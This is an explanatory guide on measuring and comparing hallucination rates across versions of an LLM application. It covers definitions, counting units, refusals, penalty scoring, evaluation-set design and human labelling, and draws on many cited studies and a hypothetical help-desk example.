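# Measuring hallucination rates across prompt versions of an LLM application and finding what caused the gains

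## What is a hallucination rate, and what can change it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to write new text, such as an answer to a question. Some of its answers contain invented content that reads as fluently as the rest. A hallucination is content in an answer that is presented as true but that the answer's stated reference does not support. The reference can be a set of documents given to the model with the question, or established fact. A hallucination rate is the share of units (claims, sentences or whole answers) that a judge, either a person or another model, labels as containing a hallucination.

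LLM developers use the hallucination rate to compare versions of a product. The rate can fall because the answers got better, but it can also fall when no answer has improved, if someone changes the definition of a hallucination, the unit being counted or the treatment of refusals.

### The parts of an application

A company's chatbot usually combines a model with other parts, and a change to any of them can change the hallucination rate. The model usually belongs to an outside provider, who may update it on its own schedule. The system prompt is text that the application places before every user's question, with instructions such as "answer only from the documents below". It can include few-shot examples, which are sample questions with answers that show the wanted behaviour. Many applications also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a store of documents for passages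 relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. Sampling settings, such as temperature, control how random the choice of each word is, so the same question can get different answers on two runs. A guardrail is a check outside the answering model's prompt that blocks, replaces or sends back an answer. For example, a second model might compare each draft with the retrieved passages.

A version is one complete configuration of all these parts. If the provider replaces the model, the developer has a new version even if the prompt hasn't changed.

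A hypothetical company tests two versions of its help-desk assistant on 50 questions, all of which the company's documents answer. Measured per answer, the hallucination rate falls from 12 in 50 (24%) for version A to 3 in 50 (6%) for version B. Between the two versions, the team added few-shot examples to the prompt and installed a guardrail, and the provider updated the model. The team is inclined to credit the examples, but it can't tell from the two rates how much each change contributed. It also can't tell what kind of gain it was, because that depends on what the team counted as a hallucination and how it treated refusals.

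### Supported is one thing, true is another

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the documents supplied to the model, and factual if it agrees with real-world facts. Most answers are both or neither, but the exceptions matter a lot when counting hallucinations.

Suppose a customer asks how much storage the premium plan includes, and the retrieved passage gives the figure as 100 GB. The assistant answers that the plan includes 100 GB and works on both Windows and Mac. The software does run on both, but no supplied document mentions it, so the addition is a faithfulness hallucination but not a factuality hallucination. Another customer asks about returns, and the assistant repeats the 30-day limit from the help page. Last month the company cut the limit to 14 days and forgot to update the page. The answer is completely faithful to the page but false, and changing the prompt won't fix it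 because the error is in the page.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two criteria as formulas. In simplified form, with $R$ for the reference, $c$ for any claim in the answer, and $R \models c$ for "the reference gives sufficient evidence for $c$", they are:

$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \ \text{ if some claim } c \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

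$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \ \text{ if some claim } c \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific, checkable and false}$$

A value of 1 marks the whole answer as hallucinated. For example, if the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference is the single word "Paris", the answer "Lyon" is a hallucination under both formulas. So is "Paris, founded in 1887", because the date is false, even though the core answer is correct. "I am not sure" does not count as a hallucination because it asserts nothing. The formulas give different results only when an answer is right and adds a true detail missing from the reference, like the line about Windows and Mac.

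To find out how often this happens, Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions from three public question sets and had three small open-weight models answer each one. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, using outside sources where the short reference was not enough to decide. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271 (90.3%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.808.

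The researchers then had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, judge the same 900 answers under four prompts. Each criterion appeared in a terse wording and in a structured wording with numbered rules and a decision tree, to separate the effect of the criterion from the effect of longer instructions. The numbers of flagged answers below are calculated from the error counts that Valjakka and colleagues report.

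| Who judged, and by what rule | Answers flagged, of 900 | Flagged against the annotator's label | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator, factual correctness | 401 (44.6%) | – | – |
| GPT-5-mini, faithfulness, terse | 654 (72.7%) | 266 | 13 |
| GPT-5-mini, faithfulness, structured | 703 (78.1%) | 317 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini, factual correctness, terse | 394 (43.8%) | 60 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini, factual correctness, structured | 397 (44.1%) | 56 | 60 |

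Every row covers the same answers. Changing only the criterion flipped 29.6% of the labels with the terse prompts and 34.2% with the structured ones. Changing only the wording flipped 9.9% under faithfulness and 4.3% under factual correctness. A team that rewrote its judge's definition between two test runs could therefore report a fall of 29 percentage points in its hallucination rate without changing its product.

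The 266 disagreements in the second row are not all mistakes, because the annotator labelled for factual correctness, while a judge instructed to look for unsupported claims should flag even true additions. Consistent with this, the faithfulness judge's false-positive rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2% when Valjakka and colleagues removed the elaborations from answers. They collected no human labels for faithfulness, though, so we don't know exactly how many flags were correct under the judge's instructions. Their references were also very short. A full help page supports many more details than the single word "Paris", so the gap between judge and annotator is probably smaller for an application that works from documents.

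Judges also differ in how strictly they read the same words. Under the original terse faithfulness prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged about 86% of the 900 answers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 about 49%. Under a factual-correctness prompt the two came out at 48% and 44%. (Judges make plain errors as well, which distort a rate in their own way.)

Faithfulness is the natural criterion for a help desk that answers from company documents, and Valjakka and colleagues accept it for such systems. They criticize benchmarks that are meant to measure truth but in practice measure overlap with a short reference.

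### One definition with blanks to fill in

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the two notions as settings of a single definition rather than choosing between them. In its opening example, a model's prompt says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who works on general question answering might call it correct. Both are right given their assumptions about what counts as the truth.

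The proposal is that anyone who measures hallucination should state those assumptions. There is a reference world $W$, which settles what is true for the task. There is a view, meaning the part of that world that the model gets to see. And there is a conflict policy $P$, which determines which source wins when two disagree. From these follows a truth function $T$ that gives each claim $c$, for an input $x$, the value true, false or unknown. With $C(y)$ for the set of claims in an output $y$, the definition reads:

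$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \exists\, c \in C(y) : \ T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

Specifying these terms for the help desk raises questions that the team may never have asked. If the reference world is the company's whole document store, an answer can be correct according to a document that the search failed to retrieve and the model never saw. The same answer fails a strict test of faithfulness to the supplied passages. If an old help page gives 30 days and a newer notice gives 14, the conflict policy has to determine which one counts before anyone can label the answer.

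Liu and colleagues depart from the usual practice in document-based systems by labeling a claim "unknown", rather than a hallucination, when the reference neither confirms nor contradicts it. Under their rule, the line about Windows and Mac would not count as a hallucination. The help-desk team does count it, reasoning that a company must stand behind whatever its assistant tells customers, supported or not. Either rule can be defended, but the two produce different rates from the same answers, so switching between them would look like progress or decline. Liu and colleagues ask what a claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" measures. That question has no definite answer without the reference, the view and the policy.

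The framework leaves some decisions open, as its proponents acknowledge, including how to split an answer into claims and how to treat hedged ones. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a benchmark of 827 Arabic questions, counts a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model states it with confidence. If the model expresses doubt, the wrong answer counts as an ordinary error. *HalluScore* also labels a correct answer with one false detail as "no hallucination" and records the false detail separately, whereas Valjakka and colleagues would mark the whole answer as hallucinated.

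### Sentences, answers and the arithmetic between them

Such disputes arise partly because people use different units when they count hallucinations. If a long answer has one hallucinated sentence, counting by sentence gives a low hallucination rate for that answer, but counting by answer marks the whole answer as hallucinated.

The share of sentences that contain a hallucination can differ widely from the share of answers that do. Suppose 1.5% of sentences contain a hallucination and each answer has 30 sentences. If errors occur independently, the chance that an answer has none is $0.985^{30} \approx 0.64$, so about 36% of answers contain at least one. Real errors tend to cluster, because a model that has misread a document often writes several sentences based on the misreading. In this example, answers average 0.45 hallucinated sentences each. If every affected answer had three, only 15%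 of answers would be affected, and if every affected answer had just one, 45% would be.

Longer answers raise the answer-level rate even when the sentence-level rate stays the same. At the same 1.5% per sentence, about 14% of 10-sentence answers contain a hallucination, compared with 36% of 30-sentence answers. Few-shot examples often lead a model to give shorter answers, so a team that adds them may see its answer-level rate drop even though each sentence is as unreliable as before. A model can also lower its sentence-level rate by padding its answers with safe sentences, even if it makes just as many false statements.

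The same change to a system can look like a large improvement or almost none, depending on which hallucination rate is reported. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* tested OpenManus, an agent system built on language models, on simulated patient cases, where it sometimes invented patients' statements or test results. The original system produced 728 hallucinations, or 3.4 per case. A version with added medical assistance and tools produced 461, or 2.2 per case, which is 37% fewer. Yet the share of cases with at least one hallucination barely changed, from 97.2% to 95.8%. The share of cases in which a hallucination got past the system's filter and affected the diagnosis fell by almost half, from 69.6% to 36.0%.

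When answers are long, it makes sense to report rates for both individual claims and whole answers. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* does this for nursing notes. It gives the average share of unsupported claims, the share of notes with any unsupported claim, and the share of notes in which fewer than 95% of claims had support. The help desk's answers run to two or three sentences, and a customer acts on the whole answer, so it is reasonable for the team to use the answer as its unit.

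### Severity, and what the answer leaves out

A plain hallucination rate gives every hallucinated answer the same weight, however serious the error. If version A has twelve hallucinated answers and version B has three, B looks four times as good, even if its three promise refunds that the company does not give and A's twelve are stray remarks about supported browsers.

The usual remedy is to grade each hallucination by its likely consequence. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, studied summaries of medical consultations. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians examined 12,999 sentences in that work and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. Of these, 44% were significant, meaning that they could affect a patient's diagnosis or management. Roughly 190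 sentences were therefore hallucinated, and about 84 of those, or 0.65% of all sentences, were significant. For the help desk, three grades would probably be enough: harmless, a waste of the customer's time, and a cause of lost money or data. Counts for each grade are more useful than an average score, which would let many trivial errors offset a grave one.

The same clinicians found omissions at a rate of 3.45%, more than twice the hallucination rate. An omission is missing content that the reader needed. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions for hospital patients, defines it as clinically important information that is in the reference text and necessary for safe care but missing from the output. Suppose a customer asks the help desk how to cancel, and the assistant lists the right steps but leaves out that cancelling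 deletes all stored files. The answer has an omission but no hallucination, because every sentence in it is supported.

Omissions need their own count because checking each claim in an answer against the documents cannot show what the answer left out. To find omissions, a judge has to list the facts from the documents that a good answer must contain, then look for each one in the answer. The denominator is therefore the number of required facts, regardless of how many sentences the model wrote. Lowering one count also tends to raise the other. For example, a prompt that pushes the model towards short, cautious answers gives it fewer chances to invent facts and more chances to leave out required ones.

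### What to divide by, and the assistant that refuses everything

Abstention, which means declining to answer, is the extreme of caution. The model may decline by itself, or a guardrail may withhold the answer. Let $N$ be the number of questions, $D$ the number that the application declined and $H$ the number of answers with a hallucination, and assume that every remaining answer is a supported one. Three rates follow:

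$$\text{hallucinations per question} = \frac{H}{N}$$

$$\text{hallucinations per answer given} = \frac{H}{N-D}$$

$$\text{supported answers per question} = \frac{N-D-H}{N}$$

The help-desk team counted refusals as hallucination-free answers, so the 47 it counted for version B could be 47 supported answers, 38 supported answers and 9 refusals, or some other mix. The table compares two of these possibilities with version A, assuming A refused nothing, and with an assistant that refuses every question.

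| | Declined | Hallucination-free | Hallucinations per question | Hallucinations per answer given | Supported answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0 | 76% | 24% | 24% | 76% |
| Version B, if it refused nothing | 0 | 94% | 6% | 6% | 94% |
| Version B, if 9 were refusals | 9 | 94% | 6% | 7.3% | 76% |
| An assistant that refuses everything | 50 | 100% | 0% | undefined | 0% |

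An assistant that refuses every question gets a 100% hallucination-free score. If nine of version B's passes were refusals, customers got as many supported answers from B as from A. B may still be an improvement, since nine customers were told "I can't answer that" when they might have been told something false. But the documents contained an answer to all 50 questions, so each refusal is also a failure and should be counted as one.

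Even when a model refuses nothing, its hallucination rate depends on the denominator. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* tested a model that checked 213 prescriptions for problems. The model raised 101 alerts, of which 42 were hallucinations, each on a different prescription, so the rate was 41.6% of alerts or 19.7% of prescriptions. After the researchers supplied the model with drug information, it raised 94 alerts, of which 10 were hallucinations, so the rate was 10.6% of alerts or 4.7% of prescriptions. Both rates fell to about a quarter of their original values, but comparing the first rate per alert with the second rate per prescription would wrongly suggest a ninefold fall.

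A hallucination test can reward an assistant for refusing to answer. *How to Measure and Prevent LLM Hallucinations*, published by the testing-tool maker Promptfoo, compares two prompts on 150 questions that tend to cause hallucinations, taken from the public data set HaluEval. The basic prompt asks for a concise answer. The tuned prompt adds five instructions, including to use only information available on Wikipedia, avoid speculation, and begin with "Unsure" if not confident. The pass rate rose from 55% to 94%, but an answer passes only if it "says that it is uncertain or unable to answer the question". A correct, confident answer therefore fails, and a model that answered "Unsure" to all 150 questions would score 100%.

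So the 39-point rise shows that the model admitted uncertainty more often after being instructed to. The scoring rule is sensible for questions that nobody could answer without live data, such as Promptfoo's first example, today's weather in New York, but it would reward the wrong behaviour on the help desk's 50 answerable questions. We can't tell from the two percentages how many of the extra passes replaced a false answer and how many replaced a true one.

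### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most public benchmarks have the opposite flaw of rewarding guesses. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why models keep guessing. Usually, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earns nothing. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns $p$ points on average and an abstention earns zero, so guessing scores higher whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers use such scores to choose models and training methods, so on this account they select for confident guessing.

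OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the argument for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with answers graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate, but the newer one hallucinated on about a third as many questions. The gap is smaller per answer given, because the newer model declined far more often and was only moderately more reliable when it did answer. It was wrong in 26 of every 48 answers, or 54%, against 76% for the older model.

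The proposed cure is an old one from school examinations, a penalty for wrong answers. If an error costs $L$ points, a guess is worth $p - L(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust to it.

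*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) tested four frontier models with a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. On SimpleQA without a stated penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to about 14%, and its correct answers from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the questions included the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by abstaining from every question.

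Abstention is a limited remedy because, as Liu and colleagues argue, a model that recognizes what it doesn't know still leaves the task undone. For example, an agent that can't find the "Submit" button on a web page may report the problem, but the form still isn't submitted. The penalty score accounts for this by giving abstentions no points. Using it requires deciding how bad an error is, which for an application is a business decision best made before the results come in.

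At a penalty of 3, the help desk's version A scores 38 − 36 = 2 points, barely above the 0 that an assistant would score by refusing every question. Version B scores 47 − 9 = 38 if it refused nothing, and 38 − 9 = 29 if nine of its passes were refusals. At a penalty of 9, version A scores −70. The company would have been better off without version A if one hallucinated answer does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as one supported answer does good.

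## Which questions belong in the evaluation set?

All the help desk's scores come from one evaluation set, a fixed list of 50 questions on which the team scores each version. A different list could give the same two versions very different rates. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests that were impossible to meet as stated, such as a request to use a software package that doesn't exist. The choice of request explained 34% of the variance in outcomes, while the choice of model explained only 15%. Thirty-three requests fooled at least 16 of the 17 models, and ten fooled none.

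### Start from the requests customers make

The first step is to write down which requests the rate should describe. For the help desk, that might be "all questions that customers typed into the support chat between January and June, including follow-ups". A written definition settles in advance whether complaints, questions about other companies' products and messages from staff count.

The next step is to remove personal data from the logs and draw a random sample. If the product is new and has no logs, the team can collect questions from future users instead. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, did this for a university chatbot by asking students what they had recently needed to know. They collected 322 questions from 89 students and compared them with 1,851 questions that a Google tool had generated from the faculty's documents.

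| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Different source pages needed | 165 | 53 |
| Share that needed the three most popular pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Share with no single page that answers them | 0% | 49% |

The last row matters most for a hallucination test. When a model writes questions from documents, the documents answer them, but about half of the students' questions were too vague or needed live data or personal details. If the help-desk team wrote its 50 questions while reading the help pages, that would explain why the pages answer all of them.

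Generated questions can also mislead a team about which system is better. On generated questions, a search that combined keywords with meaning put the right page in its top five results 89.6% of the time, against 84.9% for a search by meaning alone. On the students' questions, the combined search scored 52.7% and the search by meaning alone scored 54.5%. Kucia and Gawlik call this an inverted ranking, but the gap is only three questions out of 165, so the safer conclusion is that the advantage disappeared. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, found a similar mismatch at the Danish National Encyclopedia. Judging by generated queries, over 90% of searches needed help from a language model, compared with 27.8% judging by real ones.

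Both results are about retrieval. For a team comparing prompts, *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) is more worrying because it found generated questions suitable for tuning retrieval but less reliable for choosing the model that writes the answers. Generated questions are still useful for checking that the assistant can handle every help page and for testing cases that rarely turn up in the logs. The team should mark them as generated and report their results separately.

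### Near-duplicates and questions from the same page

A random sample of real traffic contains many near-duplicates. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) drew a test set from about 100,000 monthly requests to a company's internal AI platform. Most of the traffic came from templates with a few words changed. Random sampling preserved the mix of traffic but kept the near-duplicates. Choosing the most varied requests removed them but badly distorted the mix.

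One compromise is to mask the words that vary, group the requests that then look alike, and give each group places in the evaluation set in proportion to the square root of its size. A group of 900 requests then gets ten times as many places as a group of 9, instead of the hundred times as many expected from random sampling. This still distorts the mix of requests somewhat, but a team that records the original group sizes can correct for it when calculating the overall rate.

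Questions that differ in wording can still depend on the same page. Suppose ten of the 50 help-desk questions need the refund page and the search can't find it. One fault then costs the assistant ten answers, or 20 percentage points, and one repair wins them all back. Removing such questions isn't necessarily right, since real customers also crowd around a few topics. In Kucia and Gawlik's sample, the academic calendar alone accounted for 25.3% of the questions that had a source page. The team should instead record which page each question depends on, so that nobody later treats ten questions about one page as ten independent tests. (How many questions a set needs is a separate, statistical matter.)

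### Add known failures, with care

Random samples miss rare but serious mistakes, so the team should add questions that have caused errors before. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends adding cases similar to each failure seen in production and recording where every case came from.

Failures collected from the old version make the new one look better than it is. Suppose the old version, A, answers each of 100 difficult questions wrongly 20% of the time, at random. The team collects the 20 questions that A got wrong on Monday and runs A on them again on Tuesday. On average, A now gets 16 of them right, although nothing has changed. Both A and the new version, B, therefore need a fresh run on these questions. Even then, the comparison favors B, because the collection includes questions that expose A's lasting weaknesses but wasn't selected to expose B's. The added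 failures are useful for checking that old problems stay fixed, but they need a separate score.

### Six kinds of question

A stratum is a group of questions that share a feature and whose hallucination rate is measured separately. A hallucination test for a document-based assistant needs at least six strata.

| Stratum | Help-desk example | Good response | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | "How much storage does the premium plan include?" | The supported answer | Invention despite good evidence, and needless refusals |
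| Unanswerable | "Will the price go up next year?" (no document mentions it) | Says that the documents don't cover it | Failure to decline |
| Conflicting sources | Returns, with 30 days on an old page and 14 in a newer notice | The figure that the team's conflict policy selects | Silent choice of the wrong source |
| Retrieved text misses the answer | Premium storage, when the passages say only that paid plans include more | Declines or searches again | Guessing from related text |
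| False premise | "How do I switch on fax alerts?" (there are none) | Corrects the mistake | Building on a customer's error |
| Pressure to answer | "I'm boarding a plane, just say yes or no: can I still get a refund?" | The same facts as without the pressure | Certainty that the evidence doesn't justify |

The help-desk set covers only the first row. It can reveal invented answers and needless refusals, but not whether the assistant declines when it should. An assistant that never declines could score 50 out of 50. This is a particular problem for version B because, if all its few-shot examples show a question followed by a full answer, they may make the model more willing to answer questions it should decline, and the team wouldn't see this in the results.

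A set of only unanswerable questions would not be enough either, because it can't show whether a system also declines questions it should answer. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) compared seven methods of searching a document on 51 questions, five of which had no answer in it. With one common method, the model answered four of those five. With two other methods it answered none of them, but with one of the two it also declined eight questions whose answers were in the document, while with the other it declined none. Five unanswerable questions are far too few to rank the methods.

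Leaving out unanswerable questions can also make a system look better than it is. *TAEC* (2026) presents a method for answering questions about long documents and reports its main results on the 847 answerable questions of a public benchmark. When the 244 unanswerable questions were included, the method's lead over the system it builds on narrowed to between 0.6 and 1.7 percentage points.

### Missing, misleading and nearly right

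Questions with missing evidence and questions with misleading evidence belong in separate strata, because models can handle one well and the other badly. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) asked three small models the same questions with different passages and told them to abstain if the passages were insufficient. When the passages lacked the answer, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. When one passage contained a planted wrong answer, they answered 41.6% on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Combining equal numbers of both cases in one stratum would have given an answer rate of about 21%, which is far from the rate for either case.

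Setiawan tested one misleading passage with nothing to contradict it. For the help desk, the equivalent is a search that finds the old returns page but not the newer notice. The set should include this case and one where the search finds both, which gives the model a chance to detect the conflict. The expected response for each case must also be written down, because the answer "30 days" is faithful to the old page but false.

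Passages that nearly answer a question can also lead a model to answer wrongly. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) tested models on which disease a drug treats, using passages that named the exact disease, only its broader family, or neither. When the passages named neither, Qwen2.5 7B declined 83.8% of questions and got 2.5% wrong. When they named only the family, it declined 55.3% and got 18.1% wrong. Across three models, naming the family lowered the share of questions declined by 13.8 percentage points, after adjusting for how hard the questions were without any passage, and about half of the extra answers were wrong.

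The choice of passages determines how hard this stratum is. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) simulates failed retrieval by supplying five irrelevant documents, which is probably too easy a test. Passages about the right product but the wrong plan would be harder and more realistic. Setiawan and Rayeed and colleagues used small models. Stronger models may do better, but a team can only find out by including these questions in its set.

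Some false premises are harder to catch than others. In Dasu and colleagues' tests, the models caught a misspelled package name 86% of the time, but when a correctly spelled name belonged to no real JavaScript package, they wrote code for it 94% of the time. In *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), models answering short questions about artworks and research papers abstained more often on invented items than on real but obscure ones. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the tasks and models were different. For the help desk, it makes sense to include both invented features with believable names and real features that the documents barely mention.

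Each of these trap questions should be paired with a similar question that can be answered. Dasu and colleagues made 91 solvable requests by changing a detail in an impossible one, such as replacing an invented package with a real one. The models wrongly refused a solvable request only one of the 1,547 times they were given one, which rules out general caution as the reason they refused impossible requests.

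### Weight the strata by traffic

Rare strata need more questions than their share of traffic would give them, or there would be too few to measure. The average over the whole set then no longer describes what customers experience. To recover that, the team multiplies each stratum's rate $r_s$ by its share of real traffic $w_s$ and adds up the results:

$$R = \sum_s w_s r_s$$

Suppose the help desk's traffic is 90% routine and 10% hard questions, and the team builds a new set with half of each.

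| | Routine | Hard | Average over the set | Weighted by traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 4% | 40% | 22% | 7.6% |
| Version B | 6% | 20% | 13% | 7.4% |

The hallucination rate falls by nine percentage points on the evaluation set but barely changes in real traffic. Out of every 1,000 real questions, version B gives 20 fewer hallucinated answers to hard questions and 18 more to routine ones, or two fewer overall. This result also depends on getting the share of hard questions right. If they made up less than one eleventh of traffic (about 9.1%), version B would have the higher hallucination rate. At 5%, the rates would be 5.8% for A and 6.7% for B.

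The half-and-half design is still good because it includes enough hard questions to show the large improvement on them. The team should report the results for both strata as well as the weighted total, since opposite changes in the two strata can cancel out in the total. If errors on hard questions harm customers more, B may be worth using anyway.

The team can estimate each stratum's share by sorting a random sample of logged questions. "Hard" needs a definition that doesn't depend on the versions under test. If it meant "version A got it wrong", the stratum would favour version B from the start, just as the collected failures do. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) averages each question's score over several models, sorts the questions into ten difficulty groups, and reweights the groups to match the original mix.

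### Wording and the length of the conversation

The same request can be phrased as a casual question or a routine order, and Dasu and colleagues put each of their requests into one of ten such frames. Requests for an example "for our internal docs" produced hallucinations 64% of the time, compared with 44% for casual questions and 43% for questions from learners. The gap between the internal docs and learner frames was 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 34. Requests with deadlines and requests from a "tech lead" fell in between, at 52% and 56%, so requests that sounded routine produced more hallucinations than those that sounded urgent.

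Each request appeared in only one frame, so the frames were tested on different requests, and the documentation frame had only 23. The frames ranked in the same order after adjustment for request type, but the wide interval is a reason for caution. A help-desk team can get clearer evidence by writing the same question as a short phrase, a polite question, an instruction and an urgent plea.

Conversation length also matters. HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, starts from 950 questions about law, research, medicine and coding. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in law, research and medicine, but fell in coding.

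Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes. In the research conversations, between 3.7% and 20.5% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared later, depending on the model. Most did not, so repetition is probably only part of the explanation. Coding conversations tended to narrow from building a program to fixing one function, which gave the model fewer opportunities to make things up. The benchmark also counts whole responses in coding but single claims elsewhere, so shorter answers later in the conversation could lower the coding rate by themselves.

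Fifty opening questions don't test how the help desk's assistant handles a third message such as "And on the annual plan?" *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a benchmark of 666 human-written conversations, includes questions like this, which make sense only with the earlier turns. To compare two versions on such a question, the team should store the earlier turns and give both versions the same text. The team also needs some live conversations, in which each version continues from its own earlier answers, but the two versions will soon be answering different questions.

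### Record the evidence, then freeze the set

Before running any version, the team should write down what a good answer to each question requires. Dasu and colleagues attach a one-sentence memo to every impossible request explaining why it can't be met. For an answerable question, the team should record the supporting passage and the facts the answer must include. For an unanswerable one, it should record where it looked, since "no document answers this" is a claim about every document in the store.

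It is better to identify the supporting passage by its location in the documents than by the words of the answer. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does this because a short answer such as "5,000" can occur in many unrelated passages. It also checks that the evidence survives when software splits the documents into smaller pieces for searching. If the key sentence is lost at that stage, document preparation caused the failure, and a new prompt won't fix it.

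Some questions don't test whether a model uses the documents, because it can answer them from memory. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models correctly answered at least 35% of the questions in one public set when the supplied text was insufficient, apparently mostly from memory. To avoid such questions, *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) has people check that a model can't answer from its training alone. The help-desk team can run each question without any documents and mark those that the model still gets right.

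Finally, the team freezes the set, gives it a version number, and stores a copy of the documents with it. *A Systems-Level Analysis* used the same 500 questions in all 56 runs, so that differences between runs came from the system and not the questions. When the company changes its return limit, the expected answer changes too. The team then issues a new version of the set and reruns both versions of the assistant on it, because a score of 38 on one set can't be compared with a score of 47 on another.

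If the full set is too slow to run after every edit, a team can use a fixed subset for daily work. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) describes a team that uses subsets of 100 to 400 questions, balanced by difficulty. The paper recommends running the full set periodically to measure how far the subset's pass rate has moved from the full set's. Even a well-built set becomes a less reliable measure with repeated use, because the team fits its prompts to the questions.

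## Who decides that an answer is hallucinated, and how do their mistakes distort the result?

The help desk's counts, 12 hallucinated answers for version A and 3 for version B, depend on the judge's accuracy. Any judge, human or model, passes some hallucinated answers and flags some clean ones. These mistakes shift both rates. If the judge makes more of them on one version's answers than on the other's, the rates can show an improvement that never happened.

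### Two reviewers and an adjudicator

Researchers usually judge other methods of detecting hallucinations by comparing their labels with those of subject experts. Two reviewers label each answer independently, using written rules and the supporting documents, and an adjudicator settles their disagreements. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of medical answers, lists three possible causes of disagreement: a reviewer missed something, entered the wrong label, or holds a different view. The adjudicator should record the cause, because clearer rules mostly help with differences of view.

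Reviewers agree closely when they have an answer key. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators checked answers from 17 models against verified answers, and Cohen's kappa was at least 0.94 for every model. Checking sentences against long documents is harder. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), trained annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two agreed. The researchers therefore gave each sentence to two annotators and brought in more, up to six, if they disagreed.

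When hallucinations are rare, kappa can be low even if reviewers agree on most answers. Suppose two reviewers each flag 5 of 100 answers, three of them the same. They agree on 96 answers, but kappa is only 0.58, because two people flagging 5% at random would agree on 90.5%. In *ragR* (2026), annotators agreed on at least 95% of items, yet kappa fell as low as 0.60 on measures where nearly every statement was supported. It helps to report the counts along with kappa.

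Reviewers sometimes disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes FaithBench, a set of 75 articles with ten model-written summaries each. Annotators labelled unsupported or contradictory content "unwanted", true additions missing from the article "benign", and unclear cases "questionable". They agreed least on the benign and questionable cases. The line about Windows and Mac would be benign under this scheme, so the help desk's reviewers need a written rule that such lines count as hallucinations.

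People also overlook single errors when they label a whole text at once. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five open-weight models label each sentence of summaries that humans had already labeled as a whole. If one bad sentence is enough to fail a summary, the human label should follow the worst sentence. On two of the four benchmarks, it followed the average sentence more closely than the worst one with every model's sentence labels. On the other two, it did so with the labels from three of the five models. The researchers then reviewed a sample of summaries that humans had passed but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. Between 50% and 89% of the flagged sentences were unfaithful, depending on the benchmark.

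Whole-answer labels therefore probably undercount hallucinations, especially in long answers. The help desk's reviewers can avoid this by labelling each sentence, then applying the rule to those labels to get the answer's label.

### Claims, entailment classifiers and LLM judges

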